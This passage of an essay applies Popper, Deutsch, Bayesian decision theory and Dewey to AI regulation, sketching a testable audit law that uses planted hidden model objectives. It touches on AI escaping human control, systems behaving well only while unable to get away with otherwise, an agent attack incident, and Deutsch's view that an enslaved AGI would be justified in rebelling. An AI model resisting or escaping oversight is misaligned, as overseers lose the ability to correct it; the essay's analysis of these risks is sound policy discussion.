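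Popper thought public policy should aim to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness, partly because people agree more easily about what misery is. He also rejected making one generation miserable for the lasting happiness of later ones. He would therefore have distrusted both a ruinously expensive AI slowdown and a reckless race toward AGI if either was justified only by the happiness of people thousands of years from now.

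Deutsch applies Popper's question to institutions in general. In an interview with the economist Cowen (2021), he criticized libertarians for knowing exactly what society they want and forgetting that it will contain errors. He said that correcting those errors matters much more than getting everything right at the start. He also thinks that institutions contain knowledge nobody has written down, such as what people expect of a court, so reformers should change them gradually.

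### What a correctable law needs

Popper did not write a checklist for legislators, but his theory suggests one:

- **State the problem and the conjecture.** A law is a guess that a particular duty will reduce a particular harm. Unless legislators write the guess down, nobody can say whether it was wrong.
- **Name in advance what would count against it.** Otherwise its supporters can explain away any result.
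- **Let outsiders test it.** The people who wrote or enforce a law have reasons not to find its faults.
- **Limit the damage if it is wrong.** People can learn only from mistakes they survive and can afford.
- **Fix who revises it, and when.** A refuted law can stay in force for decades if nobody has the job of changing it.

You don't have to follow Popper to want any of this. Medical researchers register their predictions before a trial, and in 1976 Colorado passed a law under which state agencies expire unless the legislature renews them. Many other states copied it, but some later dropped it because the reviews took so much work. Giving every law a review date could create the same problem.

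### An audit law that could fail

A legislature might apply these ideas to an audit requirement for the largest AI developers as follows. The numbers are invented, and the audits would begin in January 2028, as in Illinois.

| Requirement | Draft provision |
|---|---|
| Problem and conjecture | Outsiders can't tell whether developers have overlooked or hidden dangers. Independent auditors will find serious faults, and developers will then fix them. |
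| Failure condition | In the first three years, auditors find no more than 10 of 20 faults that a state laboratory has planted, or developers leave over a quarter of serious findings unfixed after 90 days. |
| Outside tests | A second auditor, picked by lot, repeats one audit in five. Independent researchers can inspect the methods and the results. |
| Limits on damage | The law caps the cost of an audit. A clean audit gives no immunity from lawsuits. A regulator can delay a release for 30 days over a serious finding, but needs a court's permission to extend the delay. |
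| Revision | A named commissioner publishes a review by March 2031. If the law has met its failure condition, the audit duty expires a year later unless the legislature passes it again. |

The planted faults are included because counting disasters takes too long. In the earlier example, six companies and five very good years still left a one in four chance that audits had done nothing. A laboratory can instead train a hidden dangerous behavior into a model and see whether auditors find it. Anthropic's researchers tried something like this in 2025, giving four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, and the one that didn't could only talk to the model, not examine its inner workings or training data.

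Suppose good auditors find each planted fault 80 percent of the time and bad ones 30 percent of the time. Good auditors would have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding 10 or fewer out of 20, and bad ones about a 1.7 percent chance of finding more than 10. So the test would nearly always tell them apart within three years. But this calculation assumes that the faults are independent. If auditors who miss one kind of fault miss every fault of that kind, 20 faults may provide only as much evidence as four or five independent ones.

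The test would also cover only the kinds of faults the laboratory thought of. Auditors who passed it might still miss a new kind, and finding faults might not prevent disasters.

Companies that dislike the law would benefit if the auditors failed, so the laboratory should supply the test models and keep developers away from them. Auditors want to keep their contracts and might learn to look only for the laboratory's usual tricks, so the laboratory would have to keep inventing new ones.

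A government also has to choose what happens if the legislature does nothing. Under this draft, audit requirements that have failed would end, which suits people who worry most about useless regulation. People who worry most about AI would rather keep weak audits until legislators agree on something better. A government can't design a neutral repeal process, because each default makes one kind of mistake more likely.

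The review date also comes too late. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow about a thousandfold in three years. The law should therefore let events trigger a review as well. For example, the commissioner might have to reconsider the audit methods whenever a serious incident reveals something the auditors missed, or whenever the task length has quadrupled, which would be about every seven months at the current pace.

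### When the first serious error is the last

The hardest objection to basing AI policy on Popper is that it assumes people will still be around to hold the review. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error", because an existential catastrophe leaves nobody able to learn from it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, applied the objection to AI in a 2022 essay. He argued that engineers usually learn from their failures but would get no second attempt if a system powerful enough to kill everyone had the wrong goals. They can practice on weaker systems, but he expects some methods that work there to fail on the first system that could take over. A weaker system might behave well only because it could not get away with behaving badly.

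In 2019 Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or gray, meaning helpful or mixed. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. He asks us to imagine that anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from household materials, which physicists could not have ruled out before they did the research.

Popper's politics makes an exception for some irreversible mistakes. In the 1988 essay, Popper argued that no majority, however large, should be able to abolish the rule of law that lets people dismiss their government. He was willing to forbid that experiment because it could end people's ability to correct their errors. An AI system that nobody could shut down or overrule would also end that ability. So a Popperian could support strict controls on building such a system without estimating the probability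 of disaster. But she would still need a good argument that a particular project might lead to such a system, or the exception would cover every new technology.

### Deutsch's reply

Deutsch admits that we could destroy ourselves, but he doesn't think Bostrom's urn is a good picture of the danger. He told Patel that every white ball we draw reduces the number of black balls left. For most of our history, an asteroid ten kilometers wide would have killed everyone, but he says we could deal with one now, though taxes would rise to pay for it. Plagues killed a large share of humanity before anyone understood disease. He argues that the only way to prepare for a danger nobody has thought of is to learn more in general and become able to respond faster. On this view, a society that stops inventing to be safe is defenseless against the next unexpected problem.

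His point about the urn greatly changes the odds. Suppose each draw has a 1 percent chance of being black. The chance of surviving 100 draws is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and it approaches zero if people keep drawing. But if each draw makes the next one 10 percent less likely to be black, the chance of drawing a black ball is about 9.5 percent, even if people never stop drawing.

That is a good reply to someone who thinks progress must eventually kill us. It doesn't help much against Yudkowsky, whose argument is about the next ball. If that ball has a 20 percent chance of being black, later draws can't reduce that chance. Deutsch grants that the next ball might be black, but says all arguments that it will be are fallacious. But an argument for caution only has to show that it might be.

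New knowledge can also increase danger. A vaccine reduces it, but instructions for making a deadlier virus may add to it, at least until someone develops a defense, so the order of discovery matters. Deutsch is more cautious about this than his reputation suggests. Patel asked him about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Deutsch said he would not stop research just because it might produce new knowledge, but that it might be reasonable to study how to make laboratories safer first. He called this a problem of "scheduling". He agreed that stopping the research until laboratories met a standard would be reasonable in principle, but he was very suspicious of making every laboratory stop. He suspected that the pause would be unnecessary and the standard inappropriate.

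This is close to Bostrom's own idea of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. So he and Deutsch disagree partly about whether anyone can tell the two kinds apart, and whether a government would choose well. A regulator who proposed an AI pause to Deutsch would need to name the safety problem, explain why the research had to stop while people worked on that problem, and say what result would end the pause.

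Deutsch is right that delay can be dangerous, but the asteroid is a poor example. One that size hits the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, so a one-year delay would add almost nothing to the risk. Other dangers matter more. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at about one in 30 over the next century, or roughly one in 3,000 per year. Even if AI would end that danger as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would improve our chances of survival as long as it cut the risk from AI by more than one in 3,000. Ord's number is a personal judgment of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Delay could also do harm short of extinction, since disease kills tens of millions of people every year and AI might prevent some of those deaths.

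The other big assumption is about speed. In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Deutsch called runaway improvement one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario. To improve its own hardware, an AI would have to do experiments, and these take time however fast it thinks. This is a good point about hardware, but an AI can test better software on computers that already exist. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which is evidence of acceleration but not of runaway improvement.

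If dangerous abilities arrive in stages and people can undo the early failures, trial and error should work. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a failure of this kind, since both companies survived it and outsiders could investigate. If a system could become impossible to stop between reviews, the next review would come too late, and policy would have to rely on theory. Many people would prefer precautions based on an untested theory to none, but some of those precautions would probably be wrong, because nobody would have learned from experience which ones work.

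### If an AGI is a person

Deutsch rejects most of these precautions for an AGI in his sense, which is a universal explainer. He thinks Popper's account of learning implies that anything able to create explanations must do so in basically the way we do. Such an AGI would therefore be a person, and its makers' task would be more like raising a child than programming a computer. In a passage of his 2012 essay that Gizmodo quotes, he describes programming a running AGI as education and as moral and factual debate.

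Deutsch expects criticism to improve an AGI's values as well as its other ideas, since an AGI would revise both. He blames hundreds of thousands of years of near stagnation in prehistory on cultures that trained children not to have new ideas. Later societies that learned to tolerate criticism made faster progress in science and also came to be ashamed of slavery and of burning heretics. He therefore expects an AGI that grows up in an open society to become roughly as decent as the people around it.

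Deutsch also answers some practical worries. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that nobody could punish an AGI, because it could simply restore itself from a copy. Deutsch replies that the AGI would have to share its hardware with any running copy. A court could also fine the AGI, which would reduce its access to hardware. He isn't worried that AGIs would think faster than people, since people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a human brain so easily. Even if Deutsch is right in the long run, AGIs could think much faster than people for years before then.

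Pinker, who thinks a very capable machine could still have fixed goals, asked why it would mind being a slave. Bostrom's similar orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Even if Deutsch is right that an AGI must be able to revise its values, nothing so far guarantees that it will revise them toward ours. In *Existentialist Risk*, Blackman interviewed the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen, who agree with Deutsch that an AGI would be free to reject the values its makers gave it. An AGI with that freedom could presumably also reject what a good upbringing taught it.

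History only partly supports the idea that knowledge and morality grow together. Germany was a leader in world science when the Nazis took power in 1933. A follower of Deutsch could answer that the Nazis suppressed criticism and drove out many of their best scientists, and that their system lasted only 12 years. But the Nazis murdered millions in that time. Even if cruelty is bad for the growth of knowledge in the long run, that is little protection against someone who can do enormous harm quickly.

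Deutsch believes AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans, which puzzled the host of *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*. In his dialogue with Pinker, Deutsch guessed that at most one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, or at most about 80 people in a world of eight billion. We can live with 80 such people because each has limited power, so the figure is much less comforting for an AGI that can copy itself.

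Copies are also a problem for Popper's theory of democracy. If AGIs have full human rights, they presumably have the vote, though Deutsch's 2019 essay doesn't discuss voting. An AGI rich enough to rent the hardware could then create a million voters who agree with it. A society that allowed this might soon be unable to dismiss its government.

Deutsch isn't consistent about how dangerous a controlled AGI would be. In 2019 he wrote that forcing a mind into a single channel makes it worse at overcoming unexpected difficulties, which he considered fortunate for civilization. Two years later he told Cowen that whatever creativity an enslaved AGI had left would be "exactly as dangerous" as what people had feared, and that it would now be morally justified in rebelling. If control weakens an AGI enough, people should find its revolt easier to defeat, though enslaving it would be just as wrong.

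Pinker also doubts that we could ever know whether such a system feels anything. Deutsch answers that a computer can simulate everything a brain does, so denying it an inner life would mean believing in something beyond the physical brain. Pinker replies that feeling might depend on what the brain is made of, and neither convinces the other.

A government faced with a possible AGI could make two serious mistakes. It might enslave a person, or it might free a system that nobody can later control. Popper's preference for correctable mistakes seems to support temporary controls, because a government can free and compensate a system it wrongly confined, but it may be unable to recapture one that has spread. But slaveholders also said that emancipation should wait, so the controls should have an end date, and the system should have a lawyer and a way to appeal.

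Deutsch's own gradualism supports this more than he might like. He told Cowen, though he wasn't sure of the details, that the 18th-century philosopher William Godwin favored universal suffrage but objected when Portugal adopted it all at once, because its institutions weren't ready. If Godwin was right, a society that has never had AGI citizens might also need to extend rights to them in stages.

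### What Bayesians would add

A Bayesian would choose the policy with the best average result, counting the benefit of what policymakers would learn from it, which Bayesians call the value of information. They can therefore prefer a policy that looks worse in its first year, if the results will lead to better decisions afterwards.

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to allow the release of a new kind of model. If the model is safe, releasing it will bring $10 billion in benefits. There is an 8 percent chance that it is unsafe and will cause an irreversible loss of $100 billion. Releasing it now is worth

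0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2

billion dollars on average, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the model is safe, and that the delay would cost $1 billion. The regulator could then release the model only if it was safe, which is worth 0.92 × 10 − 1, or $8.2 billion. The release should wait.

Now suppose the model is just as likely to be unsafe, but the company could withdraw an unsafe model after it had done only $5 billion of damage. Releasing it immediately would be worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 5, or $8.8 billion, so the regulator should allow the release and monitor the results.

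If the error is irreversible but people would learn nothing from a year of testing, waiting is worth only $0.2 billion, less than releasing the model at once is worth. So supporters of a pause have to show that a mistake would be permanent and also say what people would learn during the pause or what protection they would build, which is what Deutsch would ask too.

Bayesians would dislike the sharp cutoff in the draft audit law. Suppose the auditors are equally likely to be good, finding 80 percent of faults, or bad, finding 30 percent. If they find 10 of the 20, the probability that they are bad rises to 94 percent. If they find 11, it is still 62 percent, yet the law would let the audits continue. A Bayesian would consider that probability along with the harm from ending good audits and from continuing bad ones, and might well set the cutoff elsewhere. A Popperian could accept a better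 cutoff but would still insist on fixing one in advance, because officials who can weigh everything afterwards can usually find a reason to keep their own program.

### Dewey and experimentalist governance

The American philosopher John Dewey was a pragmatist, meaning that he judged ideas by what happens when people act on them. He thought inquiry starts when people face a situation they don't know how to deal with, and succeeds if it resolves the difficulty. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he argued that people should treat policies as working hypotheses and revise them when they see the consequences. He also thought experts could not govern well by themselves. He compared them to a shoemaker, who may know best how to fix a shoe but has to learn from the wearer where it pinches.

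Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, two scholars of regulation, found a similar approach in the European Union and called it experimentalist governance. Central and local bodies agree on a broad goal and on rough ways to measure progress toward it. The local bodies then choose their own methods, and in return must report their results and explain them to others who tried something different. Everyone uses the comparison to revise the methods and, from time to time, the goal.

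American nuclear power companies did much of this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They founded an institute that sends experienced people from other plants to inspect each plant and shares reports of near misses among the companies. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, since another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. AI companies are in a similar position, but they compete much more directly than the nuclear companies did, so they have more to lose by sharing what they know.

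Comparison also doesn't guarantee success. One of Sabel and Zeitlin's European examples is a 2000 law that required countries to bring their rivers and lakes into good condition by 2015 and to revise their plans for doing so every six years. Well under half of Europe's surface waters had reached good ecological condition by 2021.

Experimentalists would probably let AI developers use different auditing methods, provided they published results others could compare. They might also introduce what Sabel and Zeitlin call a "penalty default" for when audits fail, an outcome so unattractive that companies would rather cooperate than let it happen. If failed audits led to state inspectors in every laboratory instead of the end of audits, developers would have a reason to help the auditors succeed. But with only six developers, experimentalists would have few methods to compare.

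### Where the three theories part

Followers of Popper, Bayes and Dewey would all want the draft law's stated purpose, outside tests and review date. They would also want companies to report near misses, because small failures are the least harmful way to learn about large ones. They disagree more about who should judge the results. Popper wanted voters to be able to remove whoever was responsible. Bayesian decision theory doesn't specify who should supply the probabilities, but in practice experts usually do. Dewey wanted the people a policy affects to help define the problem, so he might have asked nurses and translators what an AI audit should look for.

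Bayesians, Popperians and Deweyans disagree most about dangers that nobody has yet experienced. Suppose researchers argue that the next generation of models could escape human control, but no existing model has come close. A Bayesian who gives the argument a 5 percent chance of being right may support a pause, if the loss would be large enough and the pause would teach something. A Popperian would first ask whether the argument explains why control would fail, and whether it has survived serious attempts to refute it. If so, she might support the pause without estimating a probability. Otherwise, she wouldn't find a 5 percent chance persuasive. Dewey's approach helps least, because it starts from problems people have already experienced. A Deweyan could still ask engineers to stage a small version of the failure under safe conditions, so that people had an actual problem to study before deciding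 on the pause.
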